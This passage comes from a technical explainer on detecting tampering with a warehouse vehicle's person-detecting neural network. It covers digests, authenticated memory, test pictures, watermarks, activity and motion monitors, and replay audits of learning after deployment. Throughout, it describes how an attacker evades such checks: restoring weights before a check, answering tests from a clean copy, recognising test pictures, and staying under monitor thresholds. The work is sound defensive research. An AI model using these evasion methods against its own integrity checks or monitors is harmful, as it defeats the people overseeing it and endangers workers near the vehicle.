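To detect changes, the processor has to authenticate the memory as well, by storing a MAC with each piece of data and checking it on every read. With an 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes, the detector's 25 megabytes of weights would need another 3.1 megabytes. Each MAC has to cover the memory address too, or an attacker could swap two pieces of data along with their MACs.

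An attacker with access to the memory chips could also record a piece of data with its MAC and put both back later. This can't alter the weights during a drive, because they don't change after loading and a new key at each start makes old recordings useless. But if the site lowers the top speed during a shift, the attacker could restore the old limit. To detect this, the processor can keep a counter that increases with each write and include it in the MAC.

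Authenticated memory can't stop a hostile program on the same processor from altering weights that the program has permission to write, because the processor encrypts each altered weight and gives it a valid MAC.

### Calculating the detection delay

A vehicle can catch changes made by any of these routes by repeatedly hashing its loaded weights and comparing the results with approved digests. But at the speed assumed earlier, hashing all the weights takes 100 milliseconds, the entire time between two camera frames.

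The vehicle can instead divide the weights into 50 blocks of 0.5 megabytes and check one block per frame. Each check takes 2 milliseconds, or 2% of the processor's time. The 50 reference digests total 1,600 bytes, so they fit easily in protected memory.

If the vehicle checks the blocks in a fixed order, checking them all takes 50 frames. A change made to a block just after it is checked can therefore go unnoticed for 5 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 15 metres.

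An attacker who knows the order of the checks and can write to memory can alter a block just after its check and restore it just before the next one. The detector then runs on altered weights for 49 of every 50 frames, and every check passes. Rowhammer is less suited to this because an attacker usually can't flip a bit back on demand.

Choosing a block at random for each frame makes the timing of each block's check unpredictable. The chance of missing a single altered block is 49 in 50, or 0.98, in one frame and 0.98ⁿ over *n* frames. This falls below 5% at *n* = 149, so the vehicle runs for 14.9 seconds and travels almost 45 metres before the check is 95% certain to have caught the change. If the attacker has altered four blocks, 36 frames are enough.

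A compromise is to check every block once per round but shuffle the order each round. An altered block goes undetected for at most 99 frames, and the longest gap occurs when its check comes first in one round and last in the next. The attacker must not be able to see which blocks the vehicle has already checked, because an attacker could alter those without detection until the round ends.

| What the vehicle checks | Delay | Distance at 3 m/s |
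|---|---|---|
| One block per frame, fixed order | At most 5 s, unless the attacker restores the block in time | 15 m |
| One block per frame, new order each round | At most 9.9 s | 29.7 m |
| One block per frame, random choice | 14.9 s for 95% certainty, with no maximum | 44.7 m |
| "Person" threshold, every frame | At most 0.1 s | 0.3 m |

The vehicle needs 2.25 metres to stop after a check fails, and engineers can use this distance to choose how much to check in each frame. If an attacker alters the weights just as a person 6 metres ahead would have reached the threshold, the vehicle has to start braking within 3.75 metres, or about 12 frames. To check all the weights in that time, it must hash about 2.1 megabytes per frame, which takes 8% of the processor's time. Checking a single random half-megabyte block per frame would have only a 22% chance of catching the change in time.

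If someone steps out 3 metres ahead, the vehicle has only a quarter of a second to respond, so it would have to hash half of the weights in every frame. A separate obstacle sensor, such as a laser scanner that can trigger the brakes without the detector, would handle that case better.

The vehicle can also check the sensitive high-precision values, such as scales and biases, more often than the rest. If they made up 0.2% of the file, or 50 kilobytes, hashing them would take 0.2 milliseconds, so the vehicle could check them in every frame along with the thresholds.

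### Cheaper checks for neural networks

Researchers have designed several checks that require less computation than computing a digest of every weight. The first ones are mainly meant to detect an attacker who flips a few bits to destroy a network's accuracy.

RADAR (2021) divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and derives a two-bit code from the sum. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the sum by 128, which changes the code. In tests on ResNet-18, RADAR caught an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips, and in simulation it slowed the network by less than 1%. When a group's code doesn't match, RADAR sets that group's weights to zero, which restores much of the lost accuracy. A vehicle should still stop in that case, since nobody has tested the detector with those weights missing.

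A plain sum stays the same if one flip raises it by 128 and another lowers it by 128, so the check misses both. RADAR counters this by spreading neighbouring weights across groups and secretly choosing which weights to add and which to subtract. Flips in lower bits change the sum by less and can leave the two-bit code unchanged.

HASHTAG (2021) uses stronger codes but applies them only to the layers where flips would do the most damage. NeuroPots (2023) adds "honey neurons", which look like especially good targets, and checks those. Both methods save time by predicting what the attacker will target. An attacker who knows which parts the vehicle checks can alter other parts, and one planting a backdoor may not want to change the most damaging weights.

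BitShield (2025), from the group that found the vulnerable bits in compiled networks described earlier, protects the compiled program's code as well as its weights. It builds checksums of the code into the network's own calculations, so an attacker who flips bits in the checking code is likely to disturb the calculations too. BitShield stopped 97.5% of attacks on average, even when the attacker knew how it worked, and made the networks 2.5% slower.

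ObfusBFA (2025) adds random dummy operations while the network runs, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out which bits matter. A carefully aimed bit flip then has roughly the effect of a random one. Because ObfusBFA doesn't look for changes, it raises no alarm on its own, and the vehicle could continue with damaged weights.

| Check | What it covers | Cost | How an attacker might get past it |
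|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digests, one block per frame | All weights, over 50 frames | 2% of the processor's time in the example | Restore each block before its check |
| RADAR | Mainly the top bits of weights | Less than 1% slower in simulation | Change lower bits, or learn the secret pattern and make flips cancel |
| HASHTAG | The most sensitive layers | Depends on how many layers it covers | Change other layers |
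| NeuroPots | Honey neurons | Small, since it checks few weights | Avoid the honey neurons |
| BitShield | Code and weights of a compiled network | 2.5% slower on average | Replace the whole program |
| ObfusBFA | Makes useful bits harder to find, without detecting changes | Extra dummy operations | Flip more bits, or rewrite many weights |

For a 25-megabyte detector, ordinary digests are probably the best choice. They catch every kind of change, including a one-bit backdoor, and don't require guessing which weights an attacker will choose. The methods that need less computation make more sense for a model of several gigabytes, because checking a 2-gigabyte model once at 0.5 megabytes per frame would take almost seven minutes.

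### When the attacker alters the checker

All these checks can fail if the attacker has full control of the computer they run on. The attacker can stop the checking program or replace it with one that always reports success.

Designers can move the decision to stop the vehicle from the main computer to a separate safety controller, a small processor that can apply the brakes. The controller regularly sends the main computer a random challenge, as in attestation, and the main computer has to return a digest computed from the challenge and a block of weights. If no correct answer arrives in time, the controller stops the vehicle.

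An attacker can defeat this arrangement by keeping a clean copy of the weights, which takes only 25 megabytes of spare memory. The altered checker can then answer every request from the clean copy while the detector uses the altered weights.

Having the controller read the weights directly from the detector's memory is safer. But an attacker could leave the approved weights in place and direct the detector to an altered copy elsewhere, so the controller also needs to check the detector's program and the tables it uses to find its data. All of this may be impossible on a board where other components cannot access the accelerator's memory.

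The other option is to stop the main operating system from writing to the weights. VECODI, described earlier, does this on a small processor by locking the memory from a secure area. A more powerful vehicle computer could use a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to memory. After the start-up check, the hypervisor marks the weights as read-only, and even an attacker with administrator rights in the operating system can't change that setting. The hypervisor must also restrict DMA. It doesn't prevent Rowhammer, so the vehicle still needs the digests.

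### Thresholds are easier to protect

The warehouse vehicle's "person" threshold takes up only four bytes, so it can be protected in ways that would be impractical for 25 million weights. The program can store three copies and use the value that at least two share. If the copies are far apart in memory, an accidental flip or a Rowhammer attack is unlikely to change two of them in the same way.

Three copies in the same memory don't help against a hostile program with write access, because the program can change all three. One copy should be in the safety controller or another protected area. Better still, the detector can send its score to the safety controller, which compares it with a threshold that the main computer can't change.

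If the program verifies the threshold immediately before each comparison, it never uses an altered value to decide whether to brake, even though that value may sit in memory for up to 0.1 seconds, while the vehicle travels 30 centimetres. The weights, however, are checked block by block, so the detector may process dozens of frames with altered weights before the check reaches the affected block.

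OAT (2020), a system by Sun, Feng, Lu and Jha for small Arm-based devices, applies this idea to any variable that the programmer marks as critical. It enforces critical variable integrity, which means that whenever the program reads such a variable, it must find the value that the program itself last wrote there. This works as follows:

1. The programmer marks the critical variables, and the compiler adds others that affect them.
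2. Whenever the program writes to one of these variables, extra code saves a copy of the value in a protected area of the processor.
3. Whenever the program reads the variable, extra code compares it with the copy.
4. If they differ, the device records the failure in a signed report to a remote server.

Suppose the vehicle's program sets the threshold to 0.60 at start-up, and hostile software later changes it to 0.90 in memory. The change didn't go through the program's own code, so the protected copy still contains 0.60, and the comparison fails in the next frame. The vehicle should then stop without waiting for a server to read the report.

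OAT also checks that the program has followed a permitted sequence of steps, since an attacker could otherwise jump past the comparison. In tests, it slowed real embedded programs by 2.7% on average.

The same method would be too slow for the weights. The detector reads all 25 million of them for each frame. If each comparison took one microsecond, a single frame would take 25 seconds.

OAT doesn't check whether a value is sensible or who requested it. If an attacker sends a new threshold over an unprotected operator link and the program accepts it, the program's own code writes the 0.90 and the protected copy changes too. The signature and range checks described earlier have to reject the value before the program writes it.

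An attacker who can't change the 0.60 threshold could instead wait for the detector to write a score of 0.90 and replace it with 0.30 before the program compares the score with the threshold. The engineer should therefore mark the score and the brake command as critical variables too.

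## Testing behaviour instead of comparing bits

Checking weights against a digest requires a trustworthy program that can read them, which isn't always possible. A vehicle maker may buy a sealed camera module that outputs only "person" scores. An accelerator may rearrange the weights in an undocumented way. The attacker may also control the program that computes the digests. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a similar problem for companies that run their networks on rented servers, where a dishonest provider can report the digest of the original network while running a different one.

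In these cases the maker can still test the detector's behaviour by feeding it pictures with known outputs, monitoring activity inside the network, or checking whether the vehicle moves as physics predicts.

### Test pictures that react to small changes

The simplest test is the start-up check described earlier, which compares the detector's outputs for stored pictures with the recorded outputs. This check can miss a lot of tampering if the pictures are ordinary. For example, if altered weights reduce a person's score from 0.90 to 0.70, the detector still reports a person.

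He and colleagues therefore construct sensitive samples, which are pictures whose outputs change noticeably when the weights change slightly:

1. They start with an ordinary photograph.
2. They calculate how fast each output would change with each weight in the network's last layer. The picture's sensitivity is the sum of the squares of these rates, Σ(∂output/∂weight)².
3. They adjust the pixels in small steps to increase the sensitivity, and stop before the picture looks unnatural.
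4. They make 100 such pictures and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. If a neuron's output is zero, changing the weight that multiplies it makes no difference.
5. They record the correct outputs, and later send the same pictures to the running network and compare.

In one test, an attacker retrained a traffic-sign network to misread stop signs. Two sensitive samples detected the change almost every time, but two ordinary pictures detected it only 10.6% of the time. When the attacker instead compressed a network's weights from 32 bits to 8, one sample detected the change 50% of the time and ten detected it 99.96% of the time.

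He and colleagues report no false alarms, because a network normally gives the same output for the same picture. Avoiding false alarms on a vehicle therefore requires an accelerator that repeats its calculations exactly. The maker also has to create new samples for every release, because the test can't distinguish an approved update from tampering.

PBEDC, a later method for catching accidental bit flips, compares exact scores instead of final labels. Its designers flipped 1,000 random bits in a network, one at a time, and recorded which of more than a thousand pictures changed scores after each flip. They kept the ten pictures whose scores changed most often. In tests on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, comparing the scores of these ten pictures detected over 95% of new single-bit flips. Comparing only final labels detected less than 20%.

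The designers suggest running the ten pictures once for every 10,000 ordinary inputs, which adds only 0.1% to the computation. However, the warehouse vehicle takes almost 17 minutes to process 10,000 frames, and in that time it could travel 3 kilometres with altered weights.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a change to the weights alters the detector's output on a fraction *p* of pictures. A randomly chosen test picture fails to reveal the change with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently chosen pictures all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching the change is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

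| Outputs altered (*p*) | Chance that 300 tests catch it | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Time at 10 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 | 3 seconds |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 30 seconds |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| Only those for pictures with a trigger that the tests never contain | 0% | No number is enough | – |

Passing 300 tests therefore gives little assurance about changes that affect fewer than 1% of outputs. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. If all 300 show the same aisle in the same light, they may provide little more evidence than a single picture.

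Planting a hidden trigger often has side effects that tests can find. The one-bit backdoor in a traffic-sign network, described earlier, lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.16 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 0.16% of their labels. By the formula, a test with 300 ordinary pictures would have at least a 38% chance of catching it. Comparing exact scores instead of labels would probably improve that chance.

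Researchers have tried to make each test more sensitive to tampering by choosing pictures near a decision boundary, where a small change in the weights changes the label. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (IBSF; Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) looks for points where several labels are almost equally likely. Its successor, *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025), looks for places where the boundary is especially steep.

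Hoque, Riya and colleagues compared these methods on image-recognition networks in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026). In one test, they flipped up to five bits in each network, choosing flips that changed as few labels as possible. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Test pictures | Labels changed by the flips | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 0.03% | About 10,000 |
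| Ordinary pictures | 2.33% | 128 |
| IBSF | 47.24% | 5 |
| SDBF | 48.01% | 5 |

The sensitive samples did worse than ordinary pictures here, probably because their design is based only on the last layer and a score can change without changing the label. They did much better against backdoors planted by retraining, which changed the labels of 30.61% of them, compared with 6.44% of ordinary pictures. All these rates are averages over many altered networks, so detecting a change that affects fewer labels would take more tests.

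### Attackers can recognise the test pictures

As with the digest checks, an attacker who controls the detector's computer can use a clean copy of the weights to answer the test pictures. The attacker must first recognise those pictures, and Hoque and colleagues found that the best ones are the easiest to recognise.

They prove that this is partly unavoidable. If test pictures change labels more often than ordinary pictures by an amount Δ, someone who controls the network can use that difference to tell the two kinds apart with an accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, where 0.5 is guessing. For SDBF, Δ averaged 0.423, which guarantees an accuracy of about 71%. In practice, the test pictures had other unusual features, and an attacker who knew which of the five methods the owner used could recognise between 96% and 100% of them while mistaking at most 5% of ordinary pictures for tests.

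Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many pictures an owner would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels if the attacker answered every recognised test from a clean copy. The owner would need 221 ordinary pictures, or 2,589 from the best of the five special methods. They also designed pictures that were harder to recognise, but these changed labels hardly more often than ordinary ones (7.19% compared with 7.10%). Special pictures kept an advantage in only a few cases, where the attacker had prepared for a different method.

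The warehouse vehicle has another weakness if it stores its test pictures on the main computer, where an attacker can read them. The safety controller should hold the pictures instead and send them at unpredictable times through the same connection as the camera's frames. Ordinary warehouse pictures are safer against a deliberate attacker, who could make the system recognise special ones as tests. Special pictures are still useful for catching accidental faults, which don't depend on whether a picture is a test.

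### Fragile watermarks

A fragile watermark is a pattern in a network's behaviour or weights that is meant to break when somebody changes the weights. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) compares it to an alarm, as opposed to a lock. One common method works like this:

1. The maker creates a secret set of trigger pictures and chooses an answer for each.
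2. During training, the network learns to give those answers. The pattern is meant to be so delicate that even small changes to the weights disturb it.
3. Later, someone who knows the secret runs the trigger pictures. A wrong answer shows that the weights have changed.

Unlike the backdoor triggers described earlier, these serve the network's owner, but the maker must still train the network to react to them. Other methods keep the approved weights and search for suitable pictures, much as He and colleagues do. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) adjusts ordinary pictures until the network gives all labels similar probabilities. The adjusted pictures look almost identical to the originals and can reveal changes of about 0.0001 in the network's parameters.

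*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and Yin, 2024) uses pairs of pictures on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so that a shift in either direction is likely to change one of the labels. The warehouse maker could apply the same idea to the "person" threshold. Suppose one test picture scores 0.61 and another 0.59. With the approved weights and threshold, only the first should trigger the brakes. If someone raises the threshold to 0.90, neither does, and if they lower it to 0.50, both do. The pair therefore tests the threshold the program is actually using, to within 0.02.

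A watermark can also be hidden in the weights themselves. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a scheme that puts check data in the 12 lowest bits of each weight. In tests, it detected all tampering, showed which block of weights had changed and partly restored the network's performance. The warehouse detector's weights are only 8 bits long, so they cannot hold 12 bits of check data. A more recent scheme, *GHCW*, also includes data for restoring altered weights.

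These watermarking schemes require access to the weights, and if the vehicle can read the weights, a digest is simpler. A digest for each block also shows which block changed. The main advantage of the watermarks is that they can be used to repair altered weights, but a vehicle can usually reload a clean copy from storage. If it uses a repaired file, it should first check that file against the signed digest.

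Some watermarks are designed to tolerate certain changes. *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* describes test images for which the network's outputs stay the same after normal processing of the network but become unstable after malicious tampering. This could reduce false alarms for a manufacturer that converts the same detector to run on several chips. But if an attacker's change resembles normal processing, it may pass the test.

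### Monitoring activity inside the network

A monitor can also watch the network while it processes real camera frames, without using test pictures. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose adding such a monitor to the accelerator chip:

1. Before delivery, engineers run clean and deliberately altered copies of the network. For each layer, they record statistics such as the average output and the share of outputs close to zero.
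2. They train a small classifier to distinguish clean networks from altered ones by these statistics.
3. In use, counters on the chip collect the same statistics, and the classifier raises an alarm if they look wrong.
4. After an alarm, the monitor finds the layers that differ most from their clean records. It then resets any weight far outside its layer's usual range to the layer's average.

The monitor detected up to 98% of attacks on image networks and between 74% and 95% on language models. It still detected at least 93.8% of attacks when the attackers knew which statistics it used and tried to keep those statistics normal. Results were similar for networks with 8-bit and 32-bit weights.

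Small changes are harder to detect. In a 32-bit weight, flipping one of the 8 exponent bits can change the value enormously, and the monitor caught 95% to 98% of such flips. Flipping one of the 23 mantissa bits changes the value by at most half, and the monitor caught only 70% to 75% of those, with false alarms in 10% to 15% of cases.

In a separate test, it caught 91.3% of single random flips, with 4.2% false alarms. That detection rate is hard to reconcile with the rates for each kind of bit. If the random flips had been spread evenly over all 32 bits, most would have hit the mantissa, and the overall detection rate would have been about 79%.

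If the monitor raised a false alarm in 4.2% of the warehouse vehicle's frames, there would be one every 2.4 seconds. Waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 27 eight-hour shifts if frames were independent. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so false alarms would probably come in runs. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work how the monitor handles harmless changes in the network's input. In a warehouse, new lighting or different stock could cause such changes.

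They also haven't tested a finished chip. The detection rates come from simulating the counters in software on a graphics card, with a larger classifier than the one designed for the chip. They estimate from the chip design that the monitor would use less than 3% more energy and make the network about 10% slower. Using only 20 counters would reduce the slowdown to 6.3%, with a detection rate of 93.6%.

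Repair worked well in some tests. In one, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, compared with 75.3% before the attack. It worked much less well against the sign-flip attack described earlier. In that attack, 100 flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and repair raised it only to 46.9%.

The monitor also needs protection. It takes up only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory that Rowhammer doesn't affect, and only trusted start-up code can change its settings. One of those settings is the alarm level, which the design places two standard deviations above the average for a clean network. If an attacker could raise that level, the monitor would report nothing.

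### Comparing the vehicle's motion with a physical model

Some monitors ignore the network and check how the vehicle moves. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

predicted next state = A × current state + B × command

The state includes quantities such as speed and angle. Engineers work out the tables of numbers A and B from the vehicle's design or from recorded drives. Monitors based on control invariants use this prediction directly. Other monitors use an extended Kalman filter, which combines several sensors and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

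Suppose the warehouse vehicle brakes from 3 m/s at the approved 2 m/s². After one second, its speed should be 1 m/s. If someone has changed the stored deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the speed will be 2.5 m/s, and the monitor can raise an alarm. The monitor has to keep its own copy of the approved 2 m/s², because if it read the altered value, it would predict 2.5 m/s and raise no alarm.

A monitor can't raise an alarm at every small difference, because wind, friction and sensor noise all affect a vehicle's motion. It usually adds up the differences over a short period and compares the total with a threshold. *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) gives the example of a drone monitor that raises an alarm when the total error in the roll angle exceeds 91 degrees within 2.6 seconds.

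An attacker who stays just below the threshold can do a lot of damage over time. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's monitor compares predicted and measured speed ten times a second and raises an alarm if the differences over 2 seconds add up to more than 4 m/s. A constant error of 0.19 m/s adds up to 3.8 m/s, so it raises no alarm, but after a minute the vehicle is 11.4 metres from where it should be.

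Dash and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in simulation and on a real drone and ground vehicle. They falsified sensor readings and delayed data without setting off either kind of monitor. One drone strayed more than 100 metres from its course on a 5-kilometre flight, and some ground vehicles took over 50% longer to finish their missions. The researchers could usually work out the alarm thresholds by observing five to seven missions.

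The same team extended the work to eight vehicles, three of them real, in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020). The largest deviation rose to more than 160 metres, again without an alarm. The researchers partly blame the monitors' predictions, which were too inaccurate to allow tight thresholds. The predictions were especially poor when a drone switched from steady flight to landing, and an attack at that moment could cause a crash.

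The attackers in these experiments had to be able to falsify sensor readings or insert code into the vehicle's software, but they didn't need administrator rights. Someone who could write to the monitor's settings wouldn't need to be so careful, because they could raise the alarm threshold from 91 degrees to 9,100. That threshold, the length of the monitoring period and the numbers in A and B therefore belong in the signed manifest with the vehicle's other parameters.

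A motion monitor can't detect a change to the "person" threshold. If someone raises it from 0.60 to 0.90, the program doesn't command the brakes, and the vehicle drives on as the model predicts.

### Using behavioural tests alongside digests

A digest covers only the bytes that somebody chose to check. A behavioural test also exercises the hardware and software that use those bytes, so it can reveal a faulty accelerator, a swapped label table or a detector running on an altered copy of the weights.

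| What is wrong | Digests of weights and thresholds | Test pictures | Activity monitor | Motion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits have ruined the detector | Catch it | Catch it | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Flipped bits have added a hidden trigger | Catch it | May miss it | May miss it | Misses it |
| Someone has raised the "person" threshold to 0.90 | Catch it | Catch it if a test person scores between 0.60 and 0.90 | Misses it | Misses it |
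| The detector is running on an altered copy of the weights | Miss it | Catch it if enough outputs change | May catch it | Misses it |
| The brakes are weaker than they should be | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it | Catches it |

A behavioural test can't replace a digest when the vehicle can read the weights. A matching digest rules out any change to the bytes it covers, even one that alters the output for only one picture in a million. A behavioural test would need about three million pictures for a 95% chance of catching that change. A failed behavioural test also doesn't show which value is wrong, so engineers still need the digests to find out.

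At the start of each shift, while standing still, the warehouse vehicle could run 300 varied pictures, including the pair that scores 0.59 and 0.61, in 30 seconds. The maker should record the expected outputs on the same type of chip the vehicle uses and sign them with the release.

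## Systems that keep learning after deployment

The checks described so far rely on the approved values staying the same until the next release, but some systems change their own values while in use. For example, the warehouse vehicle might adjust its detector after the site replaces its lamps. Its weights would then no longer match the digest in the manifest, and the mismatch could be the result of either learning or tampering.

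The vehicle can protect its new values with a MAC, as it would a correction for wheel wear. But if someone gets the learning program to produce a bad value, the vehicle calculates a valid code for that value too. How much a check can prove depends on how much the designers let the vehicle change.

### Four designs

The safest design doesn't learn in the field. Its parameters stay fixed between releases, so digests work fully, but the detector may perform worse under the new lamps until the next release.

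With central retraining, the vehicles only collect images. The maker retrains the detector, tests it and delivers it as an ordinary signed release, so the checks on the vehicle stay the same. An attacker can still influence the images the vehicles collect, but the maker can inspect them and test the result before signing.

With limited adaptation, a large signed base stays fixed and a small part changes. LoRA, a common method for large networks, adds an adapter to a layer's weights:

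W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the fixed table of weights, B and A are small tables that training may change, and α and r are fixed numbers. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights and r = 8, the adapter, which consists of B and A, has 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The vehicle can check W₀ against its digest, but the product of B and A can still alter all million weights in use.

Learning is easier to limit when the system can change only something simple. Suppose the vehicle may learn only a correction that it adds to every "person" score, and the correction must stay between −0.02 and +0.02. In the earlier bell-curve example, the worst correction lowers people's average score from 0.80 to 0.78, and the detector misses 3.6% of them instead of 2.3%. The maker can calculate this worst-case miss rate before delivery and decide whether it is acceptable. It holds however an attacker manipulates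 the learning, as long as the program that adds the correction enforces the limit.

With free learning, the vehicle may change any of its 25 million weights. It can still check the learning program against a digest, but not the weights that the program produces.

| Design | What the vehicle can check against a digest | What a passed check proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning in the field | Everything | The values are the approved ones | Whether the detector still suits the site |
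| Central retraining | Everything | The values are the approved ones | Whether someone poisoned the collected images |
| Limited adaptation | The base, the limits and the learning program | The base is unchanged and the learned part is within its limits | Whether the learned value is a good one |
| Free learning | The learning program | The approved program is installed | Almost everything about the detector's behaviour |

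Central retraining or a tightly limited correction seems the better choice for a detector that has to stop a vehicle for people. Unrestricted learning is easier to justify where a mistake does little harm, such as when predicting which aisle will be busy.

### Attacks through the camera

In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts its parameters using the unlabelled images it is processing. Tent, a widely used method, updates the network's normalisation to make its predictions more confident.

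If a deployed network keeps updating its weights from camera images, an attacker can change the weights by choosing what the camera sees. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents an attack that steers the network using only its inputs, without access to the training data or the stored weights.

A few images can affect how the network processes all the others. As a simplified example, suppose one number inside the network averages 2 in ordinary frames and rises to 5 when a person is in view. The network subtracts the recent average, so a person stands out by 3. If one frame in ten shows a poster that raises the number to 22, the average rises to 4 and a person stands out by only 1.

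*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which attackers used a small fraction of malicious images to take control of methods that keep learning after deployment, and only a few to reduce accuracy substantially. Those experiments used standard sets of degraded photographs, so they don't show how many posters an attacker would need to put up in a warehouse.

Integrity checks can't detect this attack, because the approved program makes the change in the approved way. The vehicle needs limits on what the program may learn.

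### Small changes that add up

Suppose the vehicle may adjust its "person" threshold but rejects any single change larger than 0.01. Ten accepted changes can still take the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, at which the detector misses about seven times as many people. The vehicle therefore also needs a limit on the total distance from the approved value:

|current threshold − approved threshold| ≤ 0.02

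The approved threshold comes from the signed manifest, so the vehicle doesn't need to keep a running total of its changes, which an attacker might reset.

A limit on total distance from the approved value can also fail. If the maker signs each month's learned threshold as the new approved value without testing it, a drift of 0.02 a month adds up to 0.10 in five months. Only a full release, with its own tests, should change the approved value.

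Permitted changes can also add up. If the vehicle may raise its threshold by 0.02 and lower its scores by 0.02, the two changes together bring the average score 0.04 closer to the threshold, and the detector misses 5.5% of people. Engineers should calculate the worst case with every adjustable value at its most dangerous limit.

How far the weights have moved is a poor guide to safety, as the sign-flip attacks showed. The vehicle can instead run each adapted detector on the approved test images before using it. It should compare the detector's miss rate with that of the original release, not the previous version. If each version were allowed to miss one percentage point more than the last, ten versions could raise the miss rate from 2.3% to 12.3%. As with any behavioural test, a detector with a hidden trigger could still pass.

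### A log that an auditor can replay

If the vehicle records how it reached its current weights, someone else can repeat the steps. An entry in such a log might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
UPDATE 412
  previous entry     5be0...17a3
  state before       c91f...e402
  images used        08a7...bb56
  learning settings  71d3...90ce
  state after        f26b...3d18
```

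Each entry contains the digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But an attacker who controls the vehicle could rebuild the whole chain, so the vehicle should regularly send its latest digest to the fleet server, which keeps a copy the attacker can't reach.

The recorded state has to include more than the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, list what else affects the next update: the training program's running averages, its position in the training schedule and the data, and the state of its random number generator. They designed their system for customers who pay another company to adapt a language model and want to check the work. An audit has five steps:

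1. The trainer hands over the digest of the complete log and can no longer change any entry unnoticed.
2. The auditor then picks some updates at random.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier saved state and checks its digest.
4. The auditor repeats the updates from there, using the recorded data.
5. The auditor compares the results with the log, bit for bit.

In one test, researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights for 100 updates and saved its state every five. They planted three faults, including a false report at update 35 that the weights hadn't changed. The auditor picked ten updates, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected update 35 because repeating the calculation showed a change of 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

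Random checks often miss rare faults. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 updates at random, the chance of picking at least one bad update is 5% if only one is bad and 41% if ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on updates with unusual statistics. In two tests with altered learning rates, this reduced audit time by 49% and 67%. When the fault was skipped updates, which didn't look unusual, the audit took 38% longer. The researchers also used their knowledge of the faults to decide how many updates to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

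The fleet server could replay every update if the vehicle makes only a few hundred a day. The main drawback would be having to send the images. At 50 images of 100 kilobytes per update, 200 updates a day come to 1 gigabyte for each vehicle. The images also show people at work.

A matching replay proves that the recorded images and settings produced the weights, but it doesn't show that the images were harmless. An update learned from the attacker's poster would also match on replay. Because the log preserves the images, an investigator could find the poster later and identify every update it influenced.

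### Why an honest replay may not match

Processors round nearly every result, so the order of a calculation can change its outcome. If a processor keeps three significant digits, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in different orders, so the same untampered update can produce slightly different weights on the vehicle and on the auditor's computer, and therefore different digests.

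*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of different results on different chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips also generate different random numbers, even from the same starting seed. Many training programs have a "deterministic" setting, but it only makes results repeatable on the same kind of machine.

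If the auditor has matching hardware and software, that setting may be enough. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 updates this way, and all of them matched exactly. Repeatable calculation and record-keeping made training 13% to 50% slower for models with about 7 billion weights.

Researchers have found several ways to audit on different hardware:

- The trainer can force every processor to calculate in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way and published a digest for every update. Anyone can repeat an update on an NVIDIA or Apple graphics processor, or on an ordinary processor. Training needed about five times as much computing as with standard software.
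- The trainer can record which way it rounded certain results, so that the auditor can round them the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tested this on ResNet-50, which at 23 million weights is close in size to the warehouse detector. If the final digests differ, the two sides compare digests halfway through, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 updates, about ten comparisons find the first disputed one.
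- The auditor can imitate the trainer's chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and order their sums, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This costs the trainer nothing extra, but someone has to study each new kind of chip, and the rest of the calculation has to match too.

Accepting small differences would be simpler, but Xia and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer could add up many small shifts, each within the tolerance. This is the same weakness as in the ten threshold changes.

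The vehicle can avoid most of this trouble by learning only a score correction. It can store the correction as a whole number of thousandths and log the scores it learned from, also as whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order, as long as the sums fit in the memory set aside for them, so any processor can replay the log exactly.

### Proofs that replace the replay

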